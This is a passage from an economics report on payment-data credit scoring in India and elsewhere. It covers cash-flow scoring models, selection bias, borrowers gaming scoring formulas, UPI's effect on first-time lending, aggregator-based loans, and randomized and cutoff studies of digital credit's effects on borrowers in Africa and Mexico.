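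The shopkeeper has a surplus of ₹10,000 in each of nine months and a shortfall of ₹10,000 in each of the other three, so her surplus for the year is ₹60,000. Another applicant sells umbrellas and earns nearly all his money in the monsoon. He has a surplus of ₹35,000 in each of four months and a shortfall of ₹10,000 in each of the other eight, so his surplus for the year is also ₹60,000. These figures leave out ₹12,000 that his brother sends him in each of three lean months. If the software counts that money as income, each of those months shows a surplus of ₹2,000.

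| Applicant | Surplus months | Log-odds | Chance of default | Decision | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 9 | −2.50 | 7.6% | Approved | 19% |
| Trader, without his brother's money | 4 | −1.67 | 15.9% | Refused | 31% |
| Trader, with his brother's money | 7 | −2.17 | 10.3% | Approved | 23% |

The break-even rates assume, as in the earlier example of adverse selection, that the lender pays 10% for its money and recovers nothing after a default. A 12% chance of default gives a break-even rate of 25%. The lender could in theory offer the trader a loan at 31%, but high rates drive away safer applicants, so lenders usually refuse people whose risk of default is above some cutoff. Zhao and Cochran's simulations used cutoffs of 3% for cautious American lenders and 7% for those that take the most risk.

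The trader is the same in both rows. The brother's money may be help he can rely on or a debt he has to repay, and the bank entry could look the same either way.

The choice of feature also hurts him, because *S* measures how often he is ahead but not by how much. A model that used the yearly surplus would have given him the same score as the shopkeeper, and one that used the highest balance might have ranked him above her.

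Machine-learning models can pick up exceptions like this without anyone specifying them. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, combine machine learning with logistic regression. They calculate the regression's error for each past case, then train a series of small decision trees to predict those errors, with each tree correcting what the earlier ones left. The final score adds a share of the predicted error to the original estimate. Suppose only 6% of past borrowers like the umbrella trader had defaulted. The trees would learn that the original estimate of 15.9% was about ten points too high. If the model applied half of that correction, his score would fall to about 11%, and he would get the loan.

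### How much the records add

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such models by the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The most recent Indian study, *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments* (Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng, 2026), shows that payment records contain information that credit scores lack, though it did not measure the AUC gain. The researchers used applications to Indifi, an Indian company that makes unsecured loans to small businesses, and calculated the cashless share of each applicant's payments by value. Among borrowers with similar credit scores and loan terms, a cashless share one standard deviation higher was associated with a default rate two percentage points lower, or 13% of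 the average rate. Payments out of the account predicted default better than payments in, and records that identified the other party were more useful than anonymous or combined ones. The researchers suggest that cash makes it easier for an owner to divert the firm's money without leaving a trace.

In Zhao and Cochran's study of 424,546 American loans from 2018 and 2019, adding bank data to credit bureau records improved predictions only slightly. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning on the same bureau records raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883, several times the gain from adding bank data. Kanziga and colleagues similarly gained 0.057 over logistic regression on a standard set of Taiwanese loans by changing only the method. But Zhao and Cochran's machine-learning model still reached 0.799 using bank data alone, which could be useful for assessing someone with no credit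 history. They expected larger gains from bank data for such people, but had too few in their sample to report a reliable result.

Companies that sell these scores advertise bigger improvements. Experian's *Leading The Next Evolution In Credit With Cash Flow Insights* (2025) promises "up to a 25% lift in predictive performance" over conventional scores, which is a best case. Such a percentage means little unless the buyer knows how the seller measured it. When Zhao and Cochran added bank data to a credit score, their best model improved by 0.7% on AUC but 3.4% on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, another common measure, which is calculated only at the point where the model best separates defaulters from everyone else.

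Small businesses may benefit more than consumers. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) examined cash-flow data in small-business lending, using a sample of more than 38,000 loans from two American fintech lenders. FinRegLab (2025) said the data were particularly helpful for judging young firms and owners short of money.

The most direct Indian measurement comes from *Beyond the Bureau*, in which Rishabh (2024) linked 11,972 loans from banks and non-bank lenders to the card-machine sales of the small businesses that borrowed. The lenders made the loans between June 2015 and February 2019, before the aggregator network opened, and about 9% went bad. Rishabh trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 80% of the loans and tested it on the rest. One version used four summary figures: total card sales over 90 days, recent growth, average sale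 size and the number of sales in the last month. Another used twelve, including details from individual transactions and comparisons with other businesses in the district.

| Loans | What the model already used | AUC without payment data | AUC with payment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumers (Zhao and Cochran) | Credit score | 0.866 | 0.872 |
| US consumers (Zhao and Cochran) | Full bureau file | 0.883 | 0.885 |
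| Indian small businesses (Rishabh) | Bureau file | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Indian small businesses (Rishabh) | Bureau file, business details and loan terms | 0.68 | 0.73 with four figures, 0.76 with twelve |
| Indian owners with no score or no past loan (Rishabh) | Business details and any bureau data | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Indian owners with no score or no past loan (Rishabh) | The same, plus loan terms | 0.65 | 0.67 |

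The Indian gains are far larger, partly because the bureau file did so badly on its own. For owners without a credit history, the four figures raised the AUC by 0.08 when the model had only basic facts about the business. That gain shrank to 0.02 once the model also had the size, length and interest rate of the loan. These terms reflect what the lender had already learned about the applicant, so payment data seem to improve predictions for new borrowers most when the lender has done little checking of its own. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 1,875 loans to owners without a credit history.

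The four summary figures also supplied more than half of the total gain for the full sample. A lender could therefore get much of the benefit without a record of each payment, though it would give up some accuracy. Rishabh estimated that payment data would raise a lender's return by about 5% if the lender made only the most promising fifth of the loans, but by about 1% if it made nearly 90% of them. Within 120 days of the payout, new sales records had improved the predictions as much as the earlier records had, so lenders have a commercial reason to seek consent for monitoring.

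Card sales leave out cash takings and the business's spending, so full bank statements might predict better. On the other hand, every business in the sample already accepted cards and had borrowed from the payment company. A small shop that takes mostly cash may be harder to judge.

### Loans that nobody made

All these studies share a problem that economists call selection bias, because a lender finds out whether someone will repay only if it lends to them. Ghosh and colleagues report that a rise of two percentage points in the chance of getting a loan was a 10% increase. This implies that only about one in five applications succeeded, and their findings on default come from those loans.

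Suppose 100 umbrella traders with four surplus months apply for loans. The lender approves only the ten who have guarantors, and one of the ten defaults. A model trained on these loans will estimate such traders' default risk at 10%, but the other 90 have no guarantors and might default far more often. If the lender refuses all 100, it has no repayment records for such traders and must guess their risk from borrowers with steadier incomes. Even if 95 of the traders would have repaid, the lender would never find out, and the next version of the model would probably refuse them too.

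Selection can also make new data look better than they are. If lenders have already turned away most people with bad bureau files, the remaining files will be fairly similar and won't separate good borrowers from bad very well. Payment records, which the lenders did not use, will seem more predictive by comparison. This may explain some of the gap between the Indian and American results, although Rishabh cites research that Indian banks were slow to use credit scores, which would make the effect smaller.

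Zhao and Cochran had some protection against selection bias because their sample covered many lenders. It included people whom one lender had refused and another had accepted, but nobody whom every lender had refused. Lenders can also estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference, but they cannot check the assumptions behind these estimates. A better method is to approve a small random group of people below the cut-off and see whether they repay. This costs money, since the lender expects more of them to default.

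Selection also happens before any lender decides, because applicants need records that software can use. Zhao and Cochran dropped 43% of the people in their original data, mostly for lacking six months of history in a well-used account. Slope's system requires at least 180 days of transactions. In India, lenders tend to ask for bank records from people who want larger loans or do not qualify on other evidence, so a model trained on aggregator data learns from an unusual group of borrowers.

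### Borrowers who change their payments

Once people know that lenders score their payments, some will change how they pay, though not always dishonestly. Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2021), in an earlier draft of the Indifi study, argue that some firms take up digital payments partly to stand out from those that stick to cash. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons for saving in a digital account.

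Other changes make the scores less reliable. The umbrella trader needs only six surplus months to get a loan, which give him a score of 11.9%. If the software counts transfers from his brother as income, the brother could send ₹12,000 in each of two lean months and take the money back during the monsoon. The trader could then qualify without being any more able to repay. A filter that removes transfers between a person's own accounts would not catch these, because the money comes from someone else's account.

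In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested this kind of gaming with an experiment in Kenya, where digital lenders score people on how they use their phones. They built an app that recorded phone use and paid participants to change it. In some weeks the app offered money for a single behaviour, such as three shillings for each text sent in the evening, and the researchers used the responses to measure how hard that behaviour was to change.

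The researchers assumed that each further change in a behaviour is harder for a person than the last. In their model, the amount she changes a behaviour equals the reward divided by a number that measures how hard that behaviour is to change. In a later appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list these numbers for dozens of behaviours. At a reward of one US cent each, a typical participant would send about 29 extra texts in a week, make about two extra calls and receive less than one, since incoming calls depend on other people.

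In some weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (roughly US$10) if its algorithm classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants knew only this, while others also saw the exact formula and could try out different amounts of each behaviour on screen. Showing people the formula made ordinary prediction rules perform 23% worse.

The researchers also tested rules designed to resist gaming by relying less on behaviour that is easy to fake. In one formula for predicting income, this adjustment cut the weight on outgoing texts by about 80% and on outgoing calls by about 20%. The adjusted rules performed only 9.3% worse when they were disclosed.

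The experiment did not involve loans, and bank records are probably harder to fake than texts because faking them takes money. But the reward for fooling a lender can be much larger than US$10. Rishabh studied another 15,325 loans in India, which the payment company made itself and collected by taking 10% of each card sale. A merchant could slow repayment by asking customers to pay cash, and Rishabh describes pronounced moral hazard in these loans, meaning that borrowers have an incentive to behave worse once they have the money.

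Lenders commonly respond to gaming by keeping their formulas secret and retraining their models. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but because of it the umbrella trader may never learn that he was two surplus months short, or that the software left out his brother's money.

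## Whether credit reaches people who had none

Better predictions widen access to credit only if lenders use them to approve people they would otherwise have turned away. *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* (Alok, Ghosh, Kulkarni and Puri, 2024), the largest study of whether payment records have had that effect in India, concludes that UPI brought new borrowers into formal credit. It finds that only fintechs, the newer lenders that operate mostly online, lent to those borrowers, and that default rates did not rise as a result.

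The economists have revised the paper repeatedly since April 2024, changing its title and some of its main results. The figures below come from the newest full set of estimates, in the slides for Puri's November 2025 talk, *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (2025), unless another draft is named.

### Comparing places by their exposure to UPI

TransUnion CIBIL, one of India's credit bureaus, gave the researchers monthly totals of all consumer loans on its records from October 2015 to January 2019. The totals cover about 12,700 pincodes, India's postal code areas. They list banks and fintechs separately and group borrowers by credit score, with new-to-credit borrowers in their own group.

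Across Indian states, 1% more UPI payments went with about 0.7% more loan accounts. But richer and better connected places have more of both, so the correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other.

To better isolate UPI's effect on lending, the researchers used the fact that some banks joined UPI before others. People need a bank account to make full use of UPI, so places where the early banks held most of the accounts had a head start in adoption. That lead tended to last because a payment app is more useful when neighbours have one too. The researchers defined a pincode's exposure as the early banks' share of its deposit accounts, then compared how lending changed after November 2016 in more and less exposed pincodes.

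In the more exposed pincodes, banks made 408 first loans a month per million people before November 2016 and 418 after. In the less exposed ones, they made 235 before and 244 after. Lending grew by about nine loans in both groups, so UPI seems to have made no difference to first loans from banks. Fintechs' first loans rose from about one to 42 per million in the more exposed pincodes, and from almost none to 23 in the others. The difference between these two increases, about 18 loans, is the raw estimate of UPI's effect.

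The full model adjusts this estimate for other differences between places:

*loans = pincode effect + district-month effect + β × exposure × after + error*

Here *after* is 1 from November 2016 and 0 before. The pincode effect removes lasting differences such as wealth, and the district-month effect removes anything that hit a whole district at once, such as a drought. β is the extra growth in a pincode where early banks held every account, compared with one where they held none. Few pairs of pincodes differ that much, since average exposure was 0.47. Comparing the more exposed half of pincodes with the other half gives a 14% rise in bank lending instead of 17%.

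| Borrowers | Monthly loans per million people before UPI | Extra loans from banks | Extra loans from fintechs | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-to-credit | 325 | 0 | 12 | 4% |
| Subprime (low credit scores) | 66 | 7 | 4 | 17% |
| Prime (good credit scores) | 549 | 143 | 18 | 29% |
| All, including other groups | 1,104 | 181 | 48 | 21% |

Fintech lending grew more than twentyfold, but it started from about two loans a month per million people. Prime borrowers, whom lenders already knew and trusted, took about 70% of the extra loans, and new-to-credit borrowers took about 5%. Fintechs made all of the extra first loans, but those loans were small. Fintechs' extra loans averaged ₹17,851, against ₹167,329 for banks, so fintechs supplied only about 3% of the additional money.

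The study therefore supports the inclusion view only modestly. Its estimate implies that moving all of India from no exposure to full exposure would have added roughly 17,000 first loans a month to the existing 450,000 or so.

The fintech figures are also the most likely to have changed since January 2019, when the data end. Digital lenders now make 70% of India's personal loans by number, with an average loan of ₹18,802, according to Business Standard's *Digital NBFC loan book hits Rs 1.54 trn, up 28%* (2026). If the same pattern holds at that scale, the number of first loans could be far larger, but nobody has repeated the study on recent data.

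### Cheap 4G and basic bank accounts

Mobile data became much cheaper in India at almost the same time as UPI arrived. *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator, began its 4G service in September 2016, and that the price of a gigabyte fell from ₹228 in 2015 to ₹9 in 2020. The paper uses this change to check whether payments were driving the new lending. If they were, exposure to UPI should matter more where people could afford to be online.

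A pincode counted as having an early tower if there was a Jio tower within six kilometres by March 2017. In pincodes without an early tower, full exposure to UPI added four first loans from fintechs a month per million people. In pincodes with no exposure to UPI, an early tower added ten. Pincodes with both gained 28, 14 more than the sum of the two separate effects. First loans from banks again showed no significant change.

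UPI and cheap internet seem to reinforce each other, but cheap internet alone increased first loans more than UPI alone did. Someone who comes online for the first time can pay with UPI, but can also install a loan app, see advertisements for credit or buy a phone in instalments.

Puri concedes that Jio's choice of where to build was "not completely random". Jio went first to places with fewer people and slower economic growth, measured by how fast night-time lights were brightening. Puri argues that slower growth would make an increase in lending harder to find, so the result is if anything too low. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about the local economy, but it doesn't address loan apps, which depend on the internet itself. The researchers also repeated the test using only pincodes that already had another operator's 4G, and the effect remained, so the price of data probably mattered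 more than coverage.

The second check concerns Jan Dhan Yojana, a government programme that has opened basic bank accounts for people without one since 2014. Full exposure to UPI added 16 fintech first loans per million people in pincodes with many of these accounts, and four in pincodes with few. This fits the idea that payments give newly banked people a record they can show a lender. But the two groups of pincodes already differed before UPI, when banks made nearly twice as many first loans per head in pincodes with many of these accounts.

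### Other explanations for the increase

The researchers tested rival explanations. Before November 2016, lending followed similar trends in more and less exposed pincodes, and within districts, exposure was not related to earlier lending, population or unemployment. They also compared pincodes within squares of 0.4 degrees, about 44 kilometres from north to south, and pincodes that share a border. The estimate for fintechs' first loans fell only slightly, from 12 per million people to 11.

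The hardest problem is timing, because the government cancelled banknotes that made up 86% of the cash in circulation in November 2016, the same month UPI opened across the country. People turned to digital payments because they had no cash, and banks received a surge of deposits that they could lend. The researchers adjusted for each pincode's distance from the nearest currency chest, a store from which banks draw new notes, and found much the same results. This adjustment accounts for local cash shortages better than for the surge in deposits.

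Banks that joined UPI early may also have been more interested in technology, or may have been expanding their consumer lending regardless of UPI. Adjusting for what happened in each district doesn't rule out these explanations, because they concern the banks themselves. This concern applies mainly to the bank lending in the table, because fintechs have few branches and less reason to follow one bank's strategy. Fintechs may still have looked for the kind of customer those banks attracted.

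Even if UPI did cause the increase, payment records may not be the reason. The bureau data are totals for a pincode, so they don't show whether a borrower used UPI or whether the lender looked at her payments. Payment apps are also a good place to sell loans. Puri gives this as one reason for the growth in lending to prime borrowers, noting that Google Pay's app advertises loans from banks and other lenders, with an average size under US$360. The data count a shopkeeper who borrowed because an app made her an offer the same way as one who got a loan because a cautious lender saw her sales record.

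Credit bureaus also have no record of most loans from moneylenders and relatives, so a "new-to-credit" borrower may have been in debt for years, and her first formal loan may replace an informal one. The method measures only differences between places, so it would miss any effect UPI had everywhere at once, and the national effect could be larger than estimated.

The results also changed a lot between drafts, which is another reason for caution. In the November 2024 draft, *Open Banking and Digital Payments* (Alok, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), the number of bank loans rose by 13% in exposed areas. By May 2025 the increase was 55%, and slides also titled *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Puri, 2025) showed banks making 19% more first loans. Six months later, the increase in bank lending was 17% and the effect on banks' first loans was zero. The researchers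 had meanwhile changed how they measured exposure, among other things. The finding that fintechs made more first loans has held in every version, so it deserves more trust than any of the study's findings about banks.

The May 2025 draft also included a more direct test of data sharing. The researchers used right-to-information requests to learn when major banks opened software connections that let customers pass their records to other institutions. Lending grew most where these connections and UPI exposure were both high. The November slides and the current summary of the paper omit that test, and the summary makes no claim about data sharing.

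Some of the researchers also have links to the institutions behind the system. Kulkarni works at CAFRAL, a research centre that the Reserve Bank promotes. Alok and Ghosh wrote *Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality* (March 2026), a working paper for the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council that presents India's digital systems as a way past traditional barriers to finance. These links are no reason to dismiss the study, but an independent team has yet to reproduce it.

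### Default rates

The researchers found no sign that exposure to UPI raised the share of loans in each pincode that defaulted within a year. If lenders had become careless, more of the new loans would have defaulted. Puri (2025), in *New Developments in Financial Markets*, takes this result to mean that payment records helped lenders find creditworthy people they had been missing.

For banks, the estimated changes in default rates are precise, at a tenth of a percentage point or less for each group of borrowers. The fintech estimates are much less certain because fintechs made so few loans before UPI. Among new-to-credit fintech borrowers, exposure was associated with a default rate about five percentage points lower, but the result is only weakly significant. Among subprime fintech borrowers, the estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The average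 default rate in that group was about 11%, so the data are consistent with defaults doubling or almost disappearing.

Defaults also rose over time in both exposed and unexposed places. Among new-to-credit borrowers, the default rate at fintechs rose from 5.8% before UPI to 8.6% after, and the rate at banks rose from 1.5% to 2.9%. The fintechs' rate after UPI was about three times the banks', possibly because fintechs lend to people whom banks refuse. Default rates don't measure whether those borrowers end up better off.

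### Payment records in lenders' decisions

The pincode totals don't show whether lenders use payment records, so the researchers also obtained loan-level data for 2020 to 2023 from one of India's largest fintech lenders, which lends to owners of roadside kiosks. The lender's internal credit score is available for 18,973 of the loans. Doubling a kiosk's takings through QR codes, which customers scan to pay, was associated with a score about one point higher (the average was 15) and a loan about ₹27,500 larger (the average was ₹106,355). The interest rate hardly changed.

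This lender clearly takes payments into account, though a busier kiosk probably needs a bigger loan. Everyone in the data got a loan, so we can't tell from the figures how many kiosk owners would have been refused without a payment record.

The study of applications to Indifi, the small-business lender, comes closer to answering that because it includes the refusals. Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng classified each transaction in the applicants' records as cash or cashless from its text description, then compared applicants of similar size, age, location and credit score. Applicants whose cashless share was one standard deviation higher were two percentage points more likely to get a loan. If approved, they paid half a percentage point less in interest and could borrow 14% more.

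The researchers compare cashless records to collateral. Sharing a detailed record is riskier for an owner who diverts the firm's money than for an honest one, so an owner's willingness to share one suggests honesty.

They also found that cashless payments helped most when an applicant already looked like a good risk, with a high credit score or steady outgoings, because a detailed record makes a good score more believable. This is a difficulty for the view that payment records widen access to credit, since a person with no score has less for the record to confirm. The finding agrees with the UPI study, in which prime borrowers gained most.

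Both results are associations. Firms that go cashless may be better run in ways the controls don't capture, and a badly run firm that did the same might gain nothing. Every applicant in the data had found a fintech lender and supplied payment records, which many small traders never do.

### Loans that use aggregator data

The UPI study ends more than two years before the Account Aggregator network opened to the public. The main figures for the period since then come from Sahamati, which estimates that lenders used aggregator data in 36.8 million loans worth ₹3.82 trillion in the year to March 2026. In August 2026 it said these made up 11.8% of retail and small-business loans by number and 8.4% by value.

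These totals are partly extrapolated. Sahamati's report on the first half of that year explains the method. In that period, 16 lenders reported 9.6 million loans worth ₹934 billion. They accounted for 63.6% of lending consents, so Sahamati divided both totals by 0.636 to estimate 15.1 million loans worth ₹1.47 trillion for the whole network. The shares of all Indian lending come from dividing such totals by sector-wide figures from CRIF High Mark, another credit bureau.

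The method assumes that the missing lenders make as many loans per consent, of the same average size, as those that replied, which may be wrong. A lender that refuses most applicants, or mainly uses the data to monitor existing borrowers, collects many consents for each loan. The ten heaviest users accounted for 74.4% of consents in that half-year, so at least one of them was not among the 16. One large lender with an unusual number of loans per consent, or an unusual average loan size, could shift the total noticeably.

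The totals also count every loan in which the lender used aggregator data, whether or not the data changed the decision.

New-to-credit borrowers took 18.2% of aggregator-based loans by number among the lenders that took part in the survey. Whether that is high depends on their share of Indian lending as a whole, which credit bureaus measure in different ways. CRIF High Mark's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) counts people taking their first loan ever. TransUnion CIBIL's *Credit Market Indicator* (2026) counts anyone who had no credit score at the start of the month, which can include people who have borrowed before. Sahamati's announcement does not define "new-to-credit".

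| Source | What it covers | New-to-credit share |
|---|---|---|
| Sahamati | Aggregator-based loans at participating lenders, year to March 2026 | 18.2% |
| CRIF High Mark | All consumer loans, year to February 2026 | 8.3% |
| CRIF High Mark | All people who took a consumer loan in that year | 17.8% |
| TransUnion CIBIL | All retail loans, January to March 2026 | 15% |

CRIF High Mark's two figures differ because an established borrower may take several loans in a year, but a person can take only one first loan. Sahamati's figure is a share of loans, so the fair comparisons are with 8.3% and 15%. Depending on which definition the lenders used, the share of loans going to newcomers is either more than twice as high in aggregator-based lending as in ordinary lending or only slightly higher.

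The mix of loans and lenders probably explains part of the difference. Loans for phones, appliances and similar goods are the most common first formal loans, at 32% in CRIF High Mark's data, and they made up nearly half of aggregator-based loans in the first half of the year. Non-bank lenders make more than 60% of borrowers' first loans in India and made about 96% of the aggregator-based ones. A network with that mix would have a high share of first-time borrowers even if the bank records had no effect.

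Sahamati itself says that for goods loans, lenders mostly rely on the applicant's bureau file and typically don't need a bank statement. Applicants without a bureau file are the obvious exception, and they may be the ones bank data helps. Testing this would require comparing similar applicants at the same lender before and after it began using an aggregator.

Across consumer lending as a whole, however, first loans fell from 14.7% of all loans in the year to February 2022 to 8.3% four years later, although the number of people taking one rose from 36 million to 44 million. CRIF High Mark attributes the lower share to lenders' caution. Some decline was also likely because fewer people remained without a credit record. Credit bureaus now cover 789 million borrowers, 1.7 times as many as in 2021, according to Business Standard's *India sees sharp expansion in retail, MSME credit access since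 2021* (2026). Over the last of those four years, lenders in Sahamati's surveys made 74% more aggregator-based loans, but this did not reverse the decline in the share of first loans.

### Women's share of the loans

Women took 19.8% of aggregator-based loans by number and 19.1% by value, below their share of Indian lending generally. NITI Aayog's *From Borrowers to Builders* (2026), written with TransUnion CIBIL and the consultancy MicroSave, puts women's share of all outstanding credit at 26%. Women took 27% of new retail loans in 2025, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *Women In Credit*, a news summary of that report.

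Again, the type of loan matters. Women took 37% of gold loans, where the lender holds jewellery as security and has little need for a bank statement, but 19% of consumption credit, which is closest to what aggregators mostly support. Microfinance is another important route into formal credit for women, with 73 million active borrowers, according to TransUnion CIBIL's *Five fold credit portfolio expansion since 2017 puts women at the centre*. CRIF High Mark's *The Credit Goes to Her* (2026) reports that women also take half of all business loans by number, but only 28% by value. Business loans are a tiny part of what aggregators support.

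Aggregator-based lending includes women at about the same rate as similar kinds of lending and has not brought them in faster. Women made up 41% of people taking a first loan of any kind in the year to February 2026, up from 33% four years earlier, so the growth in women's borrowing has come largely through other channels.

### Lending from GST records

Small firms were central to the original case for sharing records, and tax returns were supposed to be among their best evidence of creditworthiness. There is much less data on the use of tax returns than on payments. Lenders rarely use GST returns that arrive through aggregators. Unsecured business loans of every kind made up 2.3% of aggregator-based loans by number and 10.8% by value. That implies an average loan of roughly ₹450,000, far more than a street vendor would borrow.

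Business Standard reports that the number of small businesses with active loans more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, to 19 million. That total does not separate firms that borrowed based on their tax returns from firms that pledged property, used a government guarantee or showed a bank statement.

Because the smallest traders file no returns, lending on tax records favours firms that are already fairly formal. Even for firms that file, the lenders in Sahamati's survey value the current data mainly for monitoring existing borrowers. Sahamati expects lenders to use the data more widely in approving loans once it includes purchases.

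## Whether new borrowers are better off

A person has access to credit if a lender will approve her, but she benefits only if she ends up better off than she would have been had the lender refused. Benefit is much harder to measure than access, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without the loan. Comparing borrowers with everyone else doesn't help much, since people often borrow because something has gone wrong.

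The Indian studies of payment records measure approvals, loan sizes and defaults. The best evidence on whether borrowers benefit comes from Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria, where lenders use software to score people from their phone or mobile-money records and lend them small sums. Studies there compared people who could borrow with very similar people who could not.

### Kenya and Malawi: customers on either side of a cutoff

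M-Shwari is a Kenyan bank account that runs on M-PESA, the country's mobile-money service. Its loans last 30 days and carry a 7.5% fee. The bank scores each customer when she opens the account and at first lends only to those above a fixed cutoff. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, surveyed 4,136 customers whose scores lay within about ten points of it. They estimated the jump in each outcome at the cutoff:

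*outcome = α + β × above + γ₁ × distance + γ₂ × distance × above + error*

*Above* is 1 for customers over the cutoff and 0 for the rest, and *distance* is how far a customer's score is from the cutoff. The γ terms adjust for the score itself, since people with higher scores may do better anyway. β is the effect of being able to borrow straight away.

Customers just above the cutoff were 11 percentage points more likely to have a loan of any kind, with no sign that they had replaced other borrowing. About 68% of households just below the cutoff had cut spending after a shock such as an illness or a lost job, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower just above it. Households above the cutoff were also more likely to spend on education, but their savings, assets and total spending were no different.

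The result on hardship is encouraging but fragile. Qualifying raised the share of customers who ever took an M-Shwari loan by only 24 percentage points, because many of those below the cutoff qualified later. If the loans alone explain the result, each extra borrower became about 26 points less likely to cut spending, which is a large effect for loans that averaged under US$5. The effect also appears only after adjusting for credit scores, since about 63% of households on each side of the cutoff reported cutting spending.

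In Malawi, the phone company Airtel offers even smaller loans, called Kutchova. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied customers who could borrow 1,000 kwacha (about US$1.40) for 15 days at a 10% fee. Among customers just below the eligibility cutoff, 55% said they were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those just above it. They found no significant effect on a broader index of financial security. A large effect was unlikely, since qualifying raised borrowing by only about US$2 over nine months, and the typical shock cost US$26 to deal with.

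Late fees made many of these loans much more expensive. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5%, but it charged 12.5% after 15 days and another 10% after 30. Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time, 47% late and 4% in part, and never repaid 11%. About a fifth of the loans that missed the deadline were repaid within a day, which means the borrower had the money in her account and Airtel took it, along with the fee.

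To test whether better information would help, the researchers also gave some customers a 15-minute recorded phone lesson on the costs and risks of borrowing. These customers learned more about the terms but borrowed slightly more often, and the share who defaulted at least once over nine months rose by 1.6 percentage points from 19.7%. Perhaps the customers had expected the loans to cost more than they did. The lesson also quoted the published late fee, which made borrowing look cheaper than it was.

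### Nigeria: approval at random

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner test, using a Nigerian loan app. The app approved half of 46,937 new applicants whatever their credit score, apart from suspected frauds, and held the other half to the usual cutoff. It also randomly varied the size of the first loan offer, from about US$3 to US$35. Loans typically lasted 28 days and cost 15–22% a month.

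The researchers interviewed 1,618 applicants about three months later. Among people the app would normally have refused, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by about US$30. It also raised a measure of well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. Cash-transfer programmes, which give people about eleven times as much money, improve mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations on average. Approval had no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks or women's economic power. Larger first loans made no difference either.

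Approved applicants borrowed less from friends and family, and not having to ask may have been a relief. But the comparison group had applied for a loan and been turned down, so some of the gap between the groups could reflect their disappointment. Borrowers also still owed 46% of the money when the researchers called, so many had enjoyed the loan but not yet felt the cost of repaying it. Only about 3% of the people in the experiment are in the final sample, and they may differ from those who didn't answer the survey.

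### Why the results differ

*Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied an online lender in Mexico that sent approved loans to its bank in batches, two to four times a day, without telling borrowers when. Applicants who just missed a batch waited about ten hours longer for their money, and the study found that this delay cut the chance of default by 21%. The effect was largest for married women, perhaps because a night's delay gave couples time to discuss the loan.

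| Country | Size of loan | Price | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | About US$5 | 7.5% for 30 days | Just above and below a score cutoff | Fewer households cut spending after a shock |
| Malawi | About US$1.40 | 10% for 15 days, up to 32.5% if late | Just above and below a score cutoff | More people satisfied with their finances |
| Nigeria | About US$15 at first | 15–22% a month | Approved at random or by the usual rule | Fewer symptoms of depression |
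| Mexico | US$75–150 | Up to 479% a year | Just before and after a batch closed | Fewer defaults when money came later |

Loan size explains part of the pattern. Kenyan borrowers borrowed about US$40 in total over 18 months, enough to cover some emergencies, while almost nobody in Malawi used Kutchova for emergencies. But loan size doesn't explain the result in Nigeria, where people borrowed more than in Malawi and coped with shocks no better.

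How long customers had held their accounts and where they borrowed before may matter. The Kenyan customers had held their accounts for more than 18 months, six times as long as the Nigerians. They also added to their borrowing, while the Nigerians partly replaced one kind of loan with another. A person who borrows from a new lender instead of her brother gains privacy but not much extra money for an emergency.

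The two results may not conflict. Using the Kenyan measure of coping, Björkegren and colleagues estimated an improvement of 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That range includes both the Kenyan result and a sizeable harm.

*The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a literature review by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, concludes that the average borrower has not gained economically but feels modestly better. Studies that can establish cause and effect have found no harm, while surveys and other descriptive evidence show growing debt stress, overcharging and abusive collection. Both findings could be correct, because an average can hide a minority who are badly hurt, and lenders that let researchers examine their loans probably treat borrowers better than lenders that don't.

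### Why repayment doesn't show that borrowers gained

Alok and colleagues found no rise in default rates where UPI spread faster, and took this as a sign that lenders had found creditworthy people. They may well be right, but people can repay loans in ways that leave them worse off.

Suppose a grocer, a tailor and a tea seller each borrow ₹20,000 for a month at 3%, and each repays ₹20,600 on time. The grocer bought stock and sold it for ₹24,000. The tailor paid a hospital bill, then raised the repayment by taking his daughter out of school. The tea seller repaid by borrowing ₹20,600 from another app. All three have the same clean record at the credit bureau. If the tea seller keeps refinancing this way at the same rate, she will owe about ₹23,900 after six months, and no lender will record a default until one of them refuses her.

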